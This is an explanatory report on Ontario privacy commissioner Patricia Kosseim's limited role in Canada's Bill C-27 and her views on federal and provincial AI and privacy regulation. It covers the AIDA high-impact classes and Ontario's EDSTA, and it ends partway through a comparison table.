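# Patricia Kosseim and Bill C-27: the committee record and her views on Canada's proposed AI law

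## Bill C-27, the committee and what the record shows of Kosseim's part

Patricia Kosseim is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, who oversees access to government records and the protection of personal information in the province. Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a federal bill that would have rewritten Canada's privacy law for businesses and created the country's first general law on artificial intelligence, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government introduced the bill in June 2022, a House of Commons committee worked on it from September 2023 to September 2024, and it lapsed in January 2025.

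There is no known record that Kosseim testified on the bill or sent the committee a brief. She commented on AIDA in July 2022, more than a year before the hearings began, and has since said a good deal about how Ontario should regulate AI, but none of these comments were evidence before the committee.

### The lists of submissions and witnesses

The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) studied Bill C-27. Kosseim's office, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), publishes a yearly list of what it has told governments and legislators about proposed laws. The 2024 list, in the IPC's annual report *From Vision to Impact* (2025), has twelve dated entries, none of which went to INDU or concerns Bill C-27. The 2023 list, in the IPC's *Beyond Imagination* (2024), has nothing to INDU either. Together, the two reports cover every month in which the committee met on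 the bill.

The 2024 list would probably include any brief the IPC sent to a federal committee, even though the IPC describes it as a list of submissions to government and to committees of the Ontario legislature. The list includes the IPC's feedback on a protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty, so the IPC seems unlikely to have left out a brief on the main federal privacy bill of the day.

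The entries also show that the office was working on Ontario bills instead. On 12 February 2024, the date of INDU's second-last meeting with witnesses, the IPC made a submission on Bill 149, an Ontario employment bill. It asked for safeguards on AI in the workplace and for an Ontario privacy law covering the private sector. In November 2024 Kosseim spoke about AI to the Ontario legislature's Standing Committee on Justice Policy. The subject was Bill 194, the province's own bill on cyber security and public-sector AI, though a reader could easily mistake the appearance for testimony on C-27.

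The website openparliament.ca, which republishes the House's transcripts, also does not list Kosseim as a witness at INDU meetings 91, 92, 94, 96, 107, 108 or 111. Its *Evidence of meeting #91 for Industry, Science and Technology* names five witnesses, mostly privacy lawyers. Witnesses at the other six meetings included academics, civil liberties groups, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the technology executive Jim Balsillie. For meeting 109, the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) list people from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

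Those meetings make up much, but not all, of the hearings. The law firm Gowling WLG kept a timeline of the whole study up to 29 May 2024 and had counted 93 witnesses by then. The timeline mentions the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, on 19 October 2023 and the privacy commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia on 12 December, but not Ontario's.

Some doubt remains, mostly about whether Kosseim submitted a brief, because a witness list would not show one. McCarthy Tétrault's *Understanding Bill C-27 from the INDU Committee review* (2024) reported in April 2024 that INDU had published its witness list and copies of the briefs it had received. Those are the authoritative records of who took part. The conclusion that Kosseim did not rests on her office's own lists, the records of individual meetings and the Gowling timeline, which all agree.

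### Why Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) is the federal privacy law for organisations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity. If a province passes its own privacy law and the federal government judges it "substantially similar" to PIPEDA, the provincial law applies instead within the province, and the provincial commissioner enforces it. Federal law still governs information that crosses a provincial or national border. Bill C-27 would have kept this arrangement. Its clause 122(2) allowed exemptions for provinces with substantially similar laws, according to the summary of the debate in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*.

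Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have general laws of this kind and Ontario does not. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #104 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Michael McEvoy, then British Columbia's commissioner, named Alberta, British Columbia, Quebec and Canada as the jurisdictions whose regulators have "oversight over the private sector". Quebec's law is especially broad. Diane Poitras, who headed the province's privacy commission, told members that it covers non-profit organisations and businesses of any size that handle personal information in Quebec.

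These commissioners had a practical interest in the federal bill. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, said her province was about to review its Personal Information Protection Act and that she was watching the bill closely because Alberta's law is deemed substantially similar to the federal one. A new federal standard could therefore require changes to Alberta's law. All three commissioners also wanted federal and provincial rules and enforcement to fit together.

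The 2019 cyberattack on LifeLabs, a medical laboratory company, illustrates the difference. The Ontario and British Columbia offices investigated it jointly. British Columbia could apply its Personal Information Protection Act, which covers businesses in general. Ontario relied on its health privacy law, which applied because LifeLabs held health information. If the same attack had hit an Ontario retailer, the IPC would have had no comparable statute to use.

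The record does not show why INDU invited the three commissioners and not Kosseim. The chair welcomed the witnesses without explaining the choice, and there is no record of whether anyone approached Kosseim or whether she declined. INDU may have chosen the three because they enforce private-sector privacy laws and she does not. That is a reasonable inference, since the invitations exactly match the list of provinces with such laws. It does less to explain why her office filed no brief, because an organisation can file one without appearing. Ontario still had a stake in the bill, because it had no general private-sector privacy law and the new federal rules would have applied directly to its businesses.

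### The three parts of the bill

Part 1 contained the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA). It would have repealed the part of PIPEDA that deals with personal information and renamed the rest the Electronic Documents Act. The CPPA kept consent as its starting point and gave individuals new rights to have an organisation dispose of their data, to move it elsewhere, and to learn more about decisions automated systems make about them. It gave the federal Privacy Commissioner the power to issue orders, which the three provincial commissioners already had. Section 18 allowed businesses to use personal information without consent for certain business activities and where they had a "legitimate interest". McLeod told INDU she feared people would lose control over their information as a result.

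Part 2 would have created the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. The tribunal would have heard appeals of some of the federal commissioner's decisions under the CPPA and imposed financial penalties, which the commissioner could only recommend. It was one of the bill's most persistently disputed features. Gowling WLG counted that it came up in 60 per cent of INDU's meetings, and in late 2024 the parties still disagreed about whether to remove it.

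AIDA was Part 3 of Bill C-27. Its stated purpose was to regulate international and interprovincial trade and commerce in AI systems, wording that places the Act under federal jurisdiction. Its main duties applied to those responsible for "high-impact" systems, who would have had to take measures against the risks of harm and biased output. AIDA also provided for public reporting and let the minister order companies to hand over records about their systems. It prohibited possessing or using illegally obtained personal information to design, develop, use or supply an AI system, and making a system available where its use causes serious harm to individuals. An AI and Data Commissioner was to help administer and enforce the Act.

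The combination was unusual, and several parties disliked it. The New Democrats and the Bloc Québécois supported sending the bill to committee but thought AI deserved separate treatment. The Conservatives wanted the AI part rewritten as its own bill. Because the bill covered both subjects, a witness who "testified on Bill C-27" may have discussed only privacy, not AIDA.

### The bill's course through Parliament

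The government introduced Bill C-11, a privacy reform, in November 2020, but it died the following year when Parliament dissolved. Bill C-27 revived the reform and added AIDA. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister of innovation, science and industry, sponsored the new bill, which received first reading on 16 June 2022.

Second reading, the debate on a bill's principle, took six sitting days between November 2022 and April 2023. According to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, the House held two votes on 24 April 2023. The first passed 205 to 109, and the second, on Part 3 alone, passed 203 to 112. The bill went to INDU that day.

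The committee began its study on 26 September 2023 with Champagne as a witness. He announced amendments without supplying their wording, and members spent part of the first weeks passing motions to make him produce it. He sent the text of the privacy amendments on 20 October and that of the AIDA amendments on 28 November, by which time the committee had held ten meetings on the bill. The AIDA amendments were substantial. They dealt with which systems counted as high-impact, added duties for general-purpose systems, divided obligations along the chain from developer to user, and strengthened the AI and Data Commissioner. Comments made at different dates may therefore concern different versions of AIDA. Kosseim's remark of July 2022 concerned the bill as introduced.

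Testimony ended on 14 February 2024. From 8 April the committee went slowly through the bill clause by clause, with industry department officials present. By 29 May it had considered eleven amendments, according to Gowling WLG: eight from the Conservatives, two from the government and one from the New Democrats. The committee then broke off until September, when it met three more times. The last of the 34 meetings in Parliament's record took place on 26 September 2024.

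According to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), the committee confirmed on 21 November that the study would stay on hold until at least February 2025, with a long list of amendments still pending. The parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, before the study could resume, and the bill lapsed while still in committee. The House of Commons lists no INDU report on the bill, so no committee text assesses the testimony or records which arguments persuaded members.

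### Kosseim's office and what it oversees

Kosseim's first term began in 2020, in the early months of the pandemic, and the IPC's report for 2024 describes it as a five-year period. As an officer of the Legislative Assembly of Ontario, she reports to the legislature through its Speaker, not to a minister, which gives her some distance from the government whose conduct she reviews.

Four statutes account for most of the work:

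- The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act covers provincial institutions. These include ministries, but also bodies such as Seneca College and the Liquor Control Board of Ontario.
- A twin statute does the same for municipal institutions, among them the Toronto District School Board.
- The Personal Health Information Protection Act applies to hospitals, clinics, laboratories and other custodians of health records.
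- The Child, Youth and Family Services Act reaches children's aid societies and similar services.

The IPC decides appeals when an institution refuses to release records, investigates privacy complaints and breaches, and can issue binding orders, which parties can challenge in court. In one case, the Ontario Court of Appeal restored an IPC order requiring the liquor board to release its statistics on thefts from stores. For provincial institutions, Bill 194 expanded the IPC's authority to make orders, allowed it to share information with its federal, provincial and territorial counterparts, and, from July 2025, required those institutions to report privacy breaches. The bill made no equivalent changes for municipal bodies, and Kosseim has pressed for them.

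In its advisory role, the IPC also comments on draft laws, publishes guidance and issues joint positions with other regulators. Most of Kosseim's statements on AI come from this work. In 2023, while INDU was hearing witnesses, the IPC worked with the other Canadian privacy commissioners on principles for generative AI. Kosseim also led a panel on AI's harms at the Global Privacy Assembly, an international meeting of data protection authorities. Earlier that year, the IPC and the Ontario Human Rights Commission had called for binding rules on the Ontario public sector's use of AI.

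Her mandate explains much of the emphasis. The IPC's 2023 law reform proposals concerned public bodies, health care and services for children and families. Private companies are involved mainly when they hold health records or work under contract for a public institution. AIDA was aimed at commercial AI, which Kosseim had views on but little jurisdiction over.

### The facial recognition hearing of May 2022

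Kosseim addressed the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 2 May 2022, about six weeks before the government introduced Bill C-27. The committee was studying facial recognition, a subject close to AI regulation. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #18 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* lists her alongside Poitras and Daniel Therrien, then the federal Privacy Commissioner.

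In *ETHI Opening Statement*, Kosseim (2022) told committee members that Canada's privacy commissioners recommended a comprehensive statutory framework for facial recognition in law enforcement. She acknowledged that some police forces were already using the technology or considering it. The commissioners issued joint guidance for police the same day. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Ontario’s privacy commissioner joins national call for legal limits* (2022), Kosseim told the committee that guidance would help but that the technology needed laws written for it.

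That testimony is good evidence that she favoured statutory limits on a high-risk use of AI. But it predates AIDA, a bill about trade and commerce in AI systems, so it cannot be treated as her comment on that bill.

She also mentioned that she had appeared before the same committee previously, in a different role. House of Commons evidence from the 41st Parliament (2011–2015) lists her as senior general counsel to the federal Privacy Commissioner, appearing with Therrien. She was speaking for the federal office then, years before she spoke for Ontario's.

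## Where federal AI rules would have stopped and provincial rules begin

Kosseim's fullest known comment on AIDA is a July 2022 blog post on the website of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, published about a month after the bill's first reading. She argued that the Act would leave much of Ontario uncovered and that the province should write its own rules. She was largely right about the public sector, but her account of which businesses AIDA would cover does not match the bill.

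### The July 2022 post

IAPP's *Ontario's IPC discussed effects of proposed federal AI regulation* (2022), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, summarised Kosseim's post on 21 July with an error. It said AIDA would not apply to "publicly-regulated businesses", which has no clear meaning, but Kosseim had written "provincially regulated".

Much of the post is about AI and human agency. Kosseim had read Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, and she worried about algorithms that steer children into school streams, target voters or predict who will commit crimes. She then described AIDA's main duties and noted that many details would have to come from regulations, but wrote, "I leave it to others to comment on the federal bill". She discussed only what it meant for Ontarians, so neither AIDA's supporters nor its opponents can cite the post as support for their position.

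Kosseim wrote that AIDA would apply only to "federally regulated businesses engaged in international or interprovincial trade and commerce". It would not cover provincial governments, public institutions or "any provincially regulated business operating within Ontario". That left large gaps in Ontario's own rules, which she urged the province to "fill in". The provincial government had already consulted on two papers, one on trustworthy AI and one on modernising privacy law, and she wanted it to resume that work.

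Kosseim did not want Ontario simply to copy the federal bill. She pointed out that federal power in this area extends only to commercial or criminal activity, whereas a province could take a broader human rights approach. A province could also write one coherent scheme for public bodies, companies and non-profits, including health care and law enforcement. She asked for research on how profiling affects children, and for consultation with the marginalised communities most exposed to automated decisions. "Most importantly", she said, Ontario had to set an example in governing its own use of AI.

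### Cross-border trade as the test

Canada's constitution gives Parliament power over trade and commerce, and gives the provinces power over property and civil rights, which includes most contracts and most business regulation. Courts have read the federal power narrowly since the nineteenth century. It covers trade that crosses a provincial or national border and general matters that affect the whole country's economy, but not the regulation of a particular trade inside one province. *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Canada and Abroad* (2022), an overview by the law firm Fasken, shows that AIDA relied on the power over cross-border trade.

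Section 5 of AIDA defined an activity as a "regulated activity" only if someone did it in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce. The activities covered were designing, developing or making available an AI system, managing its operations, and processing data about human activities for use in such a system. The definition of who was responsible for a system had the same limit. Neither definition depended on which level of government regulated the business.

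The difference is large because "federally regulated" usually refers to a short list of industries, such as banks, airlines and telecommunications companies. Most other companies, including most software companies, are provincially regulated. For example, a Toronto firm that sells résumé-screening software to employers in Manitoba is provincially regulated, but AIDA would have applied to it because it makes an AI system available in interprovincial trade. A restaurant chain that built a scheduling tool for its own Ontario staff would probably have been outside AIDA's main duties. On Kosseim's description, AIDA would not have covered either company.

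An Ontario employer that rents hiring software from a California company is a harder case. The vendor clearly trades across a border, but it is debatable whether the employer would have been managing the system's operations "in the course of" that trade. No court had to decide, because AIDA never became law.

Kosseim may have meant only businesses that operate entirely within Ontario. Her remark about provincially regulated companies would then be correct, but her statement that AIDA would apply only to federally regulated ones would still be wrong. The wording may come from employee privacy law, where the distinction is correct because PIPEDA protects employees' information only in federally regulated workplaces.

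AIDA's general offences are another exception. The prohibitions on using illegally obtained personal information and on making seriously harmful systems available did not require cross-border trade. They relied on Parliament's criminal law power, so in principle they could have applied to the restaurant chain too.

Her reading of the public sector is better supported. Section 3 excluded federal government institutions, along with products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) objected to the exemption for government institutions. The bill had no equivalent blanket exclusion for provincial institutions, but a ministry that uses an algorithm to assess benefit claims is not engaged in interprovincial trade, so the bill would not have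 covered it. Kosseim's office and the Ontario Human Rights Commission made this narrower point in their *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (May 2023), writing that Bill C-27 and the European Union's proposed AI law "would not cover the Ontario public sector". Their argument is stronger because they made no claim about businesses.

### The McMaster exam software

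An investigation by Kosseim's office shows how responsibility divides when a public body buys AI from a company. McMaster University, in Hamilton, Ontario, used two exam programs from the American company Respondus. One restricted what students could open on their computers during a test, and the other recorded them by webcam and microphone and used AI to flag possible cheating. *Bridging the Gap*, a set of slides by Gratton, Kosseim and colleagues for a 2026 conference panel, dates her office's decision to 28 February 2024.

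The IPC accepted that the university had the authority to supervise exams and needed to collect personal information to do so. But it found that McMaster had not given students adequate notice and that its contract with Respondus did not protect their information well enough. Respondus was also using students' information to improve its own services without their consent, which Ontario's public-sector privacy law did not allow. The IPC recommended changes on each point and further safeguards for the use of AI. Cardy (2024), in *Ontario Privacy Commissioner Outlines Privacy-protective Steps for Use of AI*, presented the recommendations as useful to organisations that were otherwise adopting AI "in a vacuum", without definitive standards.

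The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, which governed McMaster, places duties on the public institution, not on its supplier. The IPC therefore had to work through the university, which could demand undertakings from Respondus or stop using the product. Respondus's use of the information for its own commercial purposes might also have come under PIPEDA, which the federal commissioner enforces.

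AIDA would have applied most directly to Respondus, which was selling an AI system across a national border. If the software had counted as high-impact, the company would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and monitor whether its measures worked. This could have helped a student whom the software wrongly flagged because it tracked their face less reliably than others. Ontario's privacy law deals with such defects only indirectly, through the university's handling of personal information.

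AIDA would have added little on the issues the IPC identified. Notice to students, the terms of the contract and the decision to use the software were the university's responsibility. Even the ban on illegally obtained data would have fit poorly, because it applied only if someone had obtained the information through an offence and the user knew or believed this. Breaking Ontario's rules on the use of information is not automatically an offence.

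The case therefore supports Kosseim on public institutions, though it also shows why a province might want federal rules for vendors. Later entries in Gratton and colleagues' list involve similar arrangements. A June 2025 decision concerns snack vending machines with facial recognition at the University of Waterloo, and an October 2025 entry concerns a privacy breach involving an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes of medical appointments.

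### Ontario's missing private-sector privacy law

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) was asking for provincial rules on businesses well before AIDA existed. It made submissions in October 2020, when the Ontario government first consulted on the subject, and in September 2021, in response to a government white paper. It announced the second in *Leave no Ontarian Behind* (2021). Bill C-11, the earlier federal reform, had just died, but the IPC wanted an Ontario law whether or not the federal government tried again.

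The IPC's strongest reason for a provincial law was constitutional. Such a law could protect millions of people who work for provincially regulated companies, whose information at work falls outside PIPEDA. It could also cover charities, unions, professional associations and political parties. The summary on DataGuidance, a legal information service, mentions employers' surveillance of their staff and non-profits that hold a lot of personal information but do little commercial activity. The IPC argued that no federal law could protect Ontarians as completely, so a better federal bill would not have removed the need for a provincial one.

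The IPC also argued that an Ontario law would suit smaller businesses. The province had more than 440,000 small and medium-sized employers, who employed 86.4 per cent of the private-sector workforce, and the IPC thought a local regulator could give them more practical help. This argument is weaker, since a federal law can also set lighter requirements for small businesses. McEvoy, the British Columbia commissioner, told INDU that his province's requirements were "scalable" and that he would not expect the same of a corner store as of a company with thousands of employees. Poitras, his Quebec counterpart, warned members against relying on size alone. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she cited Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that used a great deal of sensitive information while it was still very small.

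A third argument was that one provincial legislature could coordinate its rules for businesses with those for government, hospitals and children's services, which would make it easier for them to share data for public purposes. Ontario did not pass the law, but Kosseim later made a similar case for a single Ontario approach to AI.

### The cost of two sets of rules

The usual objection to provincial regimes is that companies have to pay for compliance more than once. Poitras told INDU that businesses had raised this with Quebec when Bill C-11 was before Parliament, fearing considerable expense if they had to follow two sets of rules that were not harmonised.

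Poitras explained in the House of Commons of Canada transcript that federal and Quebec law can already apply to the same company at the same time. She added that people faced with two sets of rules may be inclined to follow the less restrictive one, so a mismatch can weaken protection as well as raise costs.

She did not conclude that Quebec should give way. Her list of mismatches consisted mostly of places where she found the federal bill too weak:

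- It would treat some de-identified information, from which direct identifiers have been removed, as no longer personal and so no longer protected.
- The federal commissioner could recommend financial penalties only in very limited situations.
- It did not require organisations to assess the privacy risks of a technology before using it, and had no specific measures on profiling.

The federal definition of anonymised data, though, was stricter than Quebec's. Quebec's legislature had allowed more flexibility after hearing from businesses, while leaving room for regulations on how organisations anonymise data.

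Bloc Québécois member Sébastien Lemire asked her about a related concern, raised earlier by Jim Balsillie, that federal standards below Quebec's might hold back innovation and investment in the province. The minister had assured members that Quebec's law would prevail there, but a company operating across the country could still have faced both laws.

McEvoy was more concerned with enforcement. Data crosses borders, he said, and businesses should not have to answer overlapping demands from several regulators. He wanted the federal commissioner's powers to match those of the provinces so that the regulators could act together. McLeod, Alberta's commissioner, worried that the proposed Tribunal might get in the way of joint investigations. Most of this testimony was about privacy rules, not AIDA. The three commissioners wanted separate laws similar enough to work together, and none asked for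 a single national regime.

Kosseim's office had given much the same answer in 2021. It said that substantially similar status would spare local companies from duplicate rules, and that well-matched laws would reduce the burden on companies trading across borders.

This answer does not fully apply to AI because AIDA, unlike the CPPA, had no exemption for provinces with substantially similar laws. If Ontario had also regulated AI developers, those selling outside the province would have had to meet both sets of requirements in full. Ontario could have avoided much of the duplication by concentrating on public bodies, employers and purely local uses, and leaving Ottawa to regulate the design of commercial products. In her post, Kosseim called for a "harmonized approach" but did not explain how the province should divide the work with the federal government.

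A patchwork of provincial rules has begun to form. According to Mondaq's *Should Alberta Enact a Standalone AI Law*, Alberta's commissioner recommended a provincial legal framework for AI in August 2025. Quebec's private-sector privacy law already gave people rights over certain automated decisions, and Ontario had passed a rule, due to take effect in 2026, requiring employers to disclose the use of AI in publicly advertised job postings. Ontario's rule is a small example of the gap-filling Kosseim had in mind, since employment is mostly a provincial matter. It also adds to the differences that companies hiring in both Quebec and Ontario have to track.

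### Ottawa's next attempt

In 2022 Kosseim had wanted provincial rules to fit around a federal AI law, but by May 2025 she was asking Ontario to go ahead without one. In *Privacy and the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a speech to corporate privacy officers, Kosseim (2025) said the prospects for Bill C-27 remained unclear, although the bill had lapsed in January. She also saw governments abroad, particularly the new American administration, turning away from safety rules. With the federal government undecided, she said, Ontario had "a real opportunity to lead".

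The next federal privacy bill, C-36, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), was introduced on 15 June 2026. It was still at second reading on 25 August, according to parliamentary records.

Bill C-36 would replace the main privacy part of PIPEDA. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) lists recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, a new regulator and stronger enforcement among the bill's features. According to Gowling WLG, the maximum penalties are $10 million or 3 per cent of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and $25 million or 5 per cent for certain offences.

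The law firm WeirFoulds describes AI regulation as "unbundled" from privacy in Bill C-36, with no equivalent of AIDA's rules for high-impact systems. The bill would still affect many uses of AI because it includes provisions on automated decision-making. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, told INDU on the day he introduced the bill that there would be transparency when an algorithm makes a decision about someone's mortgage or job.

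At the same meeting, Bloc member Gabriel Ste-Marie asked whether a bill like Part 3 of C-27 would follow. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) records that Solomon replied with the job, training and adoption targets in the government's new AI strategy. When pressed on protections, he pointed to the privacy bill and a separate social media bill that also covers AI chatbots. He did not commit to a general AI law or rule one out.

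In Ontario, Bill C-36 would leave the boundary between federal and provincial rules roughly where PIPEDA put it. According to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), the bill would cover personal information in commercial activities and information about certain employees. It would apply to an Ontario retailer's customer data, but not to most information about the retailer's staff or to a university's decision to monitor its students with AI.

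The rules for universities and other public institutions have to come from Ontario, but in April 2026 the province's AI law was still waiting for the regulations that would give it effect. *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026) reported that complaint from Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology. Kosseim had also used the phrase "empty shell" in her speech eleven months earlier.

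## Which AI systems the law should cover and what it should require

AIDA had a gap similar to the one in Ontario's law. Its main duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, but the bill the government introduced in June 2022 did not define that term. According to Charland, Savoie and van den Berg's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (2022), a system would count as high-impact if it met criteria the government would set later by regulation.

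Companies would have had to decide for themselves whether a system met the criteria, and keep records of their reasons. If it did, they would have had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that their measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause "material harm". Harm meant physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to property or economic loss. Biased output meant output that treated people worse, without justification, on a ground such as race or sex that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. Regulations were to set the criteria and define "material harm", and no system would have counted as high-impact until the government wrote them.

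### The seven classes of 2023

The minister's amendments of November 2023 replaced the open definition with a list. In the text from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), his department, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within one of seven classes:

1. Decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal.
2. Decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, what kind, at what cost and in what order of priority.
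3. Processing biometric information to identify people, except to authenticate someone who consents, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind.
4. Moderating content on online platforms, or deciding how prominently to present it.
5. Health care and emergency services, except for uses that fall under the rules on medical devices.
6. Use by a court or administrative body in deciding the case of someone before it.
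7. Helping police and other peace officers enforce the law.

The last two classes concern public bodies, which AIDA did not regulate. Its duties would have applied to companies that sold such systems across a border for courts or police to use.

Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation. It first had to consider how severe and widespread the harm (including harm to human rights) might be, who would suffer it, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

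The amendments also divided the duties by role. A company that supplied a machine learning model for a high-impact system had to deal with the risk of biased output and prepare a "model card" describing the model. The company that first put the whole system on the market had to assess its intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, test its safeguards, make sure it worked reliably even in unusual conditions, and build in features for human oversight. The system's operator had to provide that oversight and let users give feedback. If the system caused serious harm, the operator had to stop it until new safeguards were in place and report the harm to the AI and Data Commissioner.

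A few duties would have applied to more than high-impact systems. Any system that a person might mistake for a human would have had to identify itself as AI, and developers of general-purpose systems would have had to make their best efforts to let people detect AI-generated content. These proposals lapsed with the bill, but the federal government has since launched a public consultation on AI transparency that covers deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents (Canadian HR Reporter, *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency*, 2026).

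### Objections from business and civil society

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) told INDU that the classes would cover many low-risk systems, because the list set no minimum level of harm. It said that "services" could include home maintenance or entertainment, and that a headset that tracks a player's hands might be assessing "behaviour". The Chamber wanted the employment class to cover only decisions that have serious effects and that no human reviews, and it wanted INDU to drop the content moderation class. It thought the list was materially broader than the "high-risk" category in the European Union's AI Act.

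The department had already answered part of this in its guide to the amendments, where it explained that the duties would grow with the risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need little mitigation. The Chamber pointed out that the guide had no legal force. That was a fair point, because the amendments wrote proportionality into the rules on accountability frameworks and enforcement, but for risk assessment and mitigation it would have depended mostly on regulations.

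The Chamber's proposals were not entirely consistent. It wanted to limit the services class to government services, but also wanted the law to focus on areas such as credit, housing and insurance, where the provider is usually a private company.

Civil society groups thought the definition gave people too little protection. In *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024) objected that it relied on intended uses alone, with no criteria in the Act for what made a use high-impact. They asked INDU to remove AIDA from the bill so that the government could consult the public and redraft it. If members kept AIDA in the bill, the group wanted human rights impact assessments for all AI systems and an outright ban on "unacceptable risk" uses such as facial recognition in public places.

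The amendments listed factors for cabinet to consider when changing the classes, so the complaint about criteria was only partly right. The reliance on intended use was a more serious weakness. Suppliers had to consider other foreseeable uses only if their system was already high-impact or was a general-purpose system, one designed for use in many fields. A company that sold a specialised tool for ranking research papers might have had neither set of duties, even if some customers used it to rank job applicants.

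The federal privacy commissioner's staff were more favourable. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Issue Sheets on the Study of Bill C-27* (2023), briefing notes written before the legal text was available, called the proposals "generally positive" but noted that many high-impact systems would fall under both AIDA and the CPPA, with overlapping paperwork.

### Whether exam-proctoring software would have counted

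Education was not one of the seven classes, so exam software of the kind McMaster used would have had to qualify under another, and the biometric class fits best. Software that analyses a student's face or movements to flag possible cheating assesses behaviour, so it would probably have been high-impact if the webcam images counted as biometric information, a term the amendments did not define. A program that only stops students from opening other windows would have been outside the class.

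The class on courts and administrative bodies is less likely to apply. A university disciplinary panel might qualify as an administrative body, but the software is meant to monitor exams, not decide cases.

The Chamber wanted the behaviour class to cover only systems that identify emotional states, which would have excluded most proctoring software from it. But the Chamber also listed education among the areas where AI can have serious consequences, so the software might have been covered on that basis.

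### What Kosseim wanted from Ontario's law

Kosseim is not known to have commented on either version of the high-impact definition. Her July 2022 post noted only that regulations would have to supply many of AIDA's details. In November 2024, she told the Ontario legislature's justice committee, in remarks published as *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, that Bill C-27 was one of several laws and proposals under which an independent privacy commissioner would oversee the use of personal information in automated decisions. Her description fits the bill's CPPA rather than AIDA.

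Kosseim was much more specific about Bill 194, which created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA), Ontario's law on public-sector AI. In her May 2025 speech, she said her office's main recommendations on AI were that the law should be based on risk, include ethical principles, set clear "no-go zones" and provide for independent oversight.

A risk-based law puts heavier duties on uses that can do more harm, which was also the idea behind AIDA's high-impact category. No-go zones are uses that the law bans outright. Kosseim told the justice committee that these should be prohibitions "we can all agree" on as a society, but she did not name any then or in the 2025 speech. It is therefore unclear what her bans would have covered, including whether they would have extended to the public facial recognition that Balsillie and colleagues wanted AIDA to prohibit.

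Her ethical principles are more detailed. There are six, and in the speech she explained what each would require of public institutions:

- **Valid and reliable.** AI systems should meet independent testing standards and work as intended in the setting where an institution uses them.
- **Safe.** They should support life, physical and mental health, economic security and the environment. Institutions should monitor them from conception until they retire them.
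- **Privacy protective.** Institutions need legal authority for the personal data they use, including training data. They should plan for privacy risks from the start, keep data secure and outputs accurate, and let people opt out of automated decisions where appropriate.
- **Transparent.** Institutions should be able to explain how their systems work. They should tell people when they are dealing with AI and when it has played a part in a decision about them.
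- **Accountable.** Someone must be responsible for the system and able to intervene while it is running. Institutions should assess its effects beforehand and document important decisions, people should be able to challenge those decisions, and an independent body should be able to order corrections.
- **Human rights affirming.** Systems should treat individuals and communities fairly, with particular attention to groups that have faced discrimination.

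Several of these resemble the duties in the AIDA amendments, especially on testing, human oversight and impact assessments. The clearest difference is the right to challenge a decision, which AIDA did not provide.

Some of the principles would be easier to enforce than others. A regulator can check whether a ministry told applicants that it used AI, but would have much more difficulty deciding whether a system "supports" economic security. Even if the legislature had put all six principles into the Act, institutions would have needed more detailed rules to know what to do.

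### The "empty shell"

The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (EDSTA) took effect in January 2025. Its sections on informing the public about AI, accountability, risk management and human oversight apply only to the public bodies that regulations name, in the circumstances that regulations describe. Regulations must also supply most of the content of these rules and any bans. Breaking the rules would not make a decision invalid, so someone who was refused a benefit by a ministry could not overturn the refusal merely by showing that the ministry had broken them.

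In May 2025, Kosseim called EDSTA a "highly laudable, relevant and timely initiative" but said that for now it was "no more than an empty shell". She said the text of the Act included none of her office's recommendations. It covers some of the same subjects as her principles, such as transparency and accountability, but she wanted the protections themselves in the statute.

The usual defence of this kind of law is that a government can change regulations more easily than statutes as technology develops. The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an AI policy database entry, makes this case for EDSTA, though not in reply to Kosseim. Champagne's department gave the same reason for letting cabinet change AIDA's list of classes.

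This is a good argument for leaving technical standards to regulation, since they can go out of date quickly. It is less convincing for basic principles or for bans on the most harmful uses, which should change slowly. It also works only if the government makes the regulations.

The two laws left different things to regulation:

| | AIDA as introduced (2022) | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | EDSTA (2024) |
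|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Businesses responsible for AI systems in cross-border trade | Model suppliers, system suppliers and operators in cross-border trade | Public bodies that regulations name |
| Which uses count | Those that meet criteria in regulations | Seven classes in the Act, which cabinet could change | Those that regulations describe |
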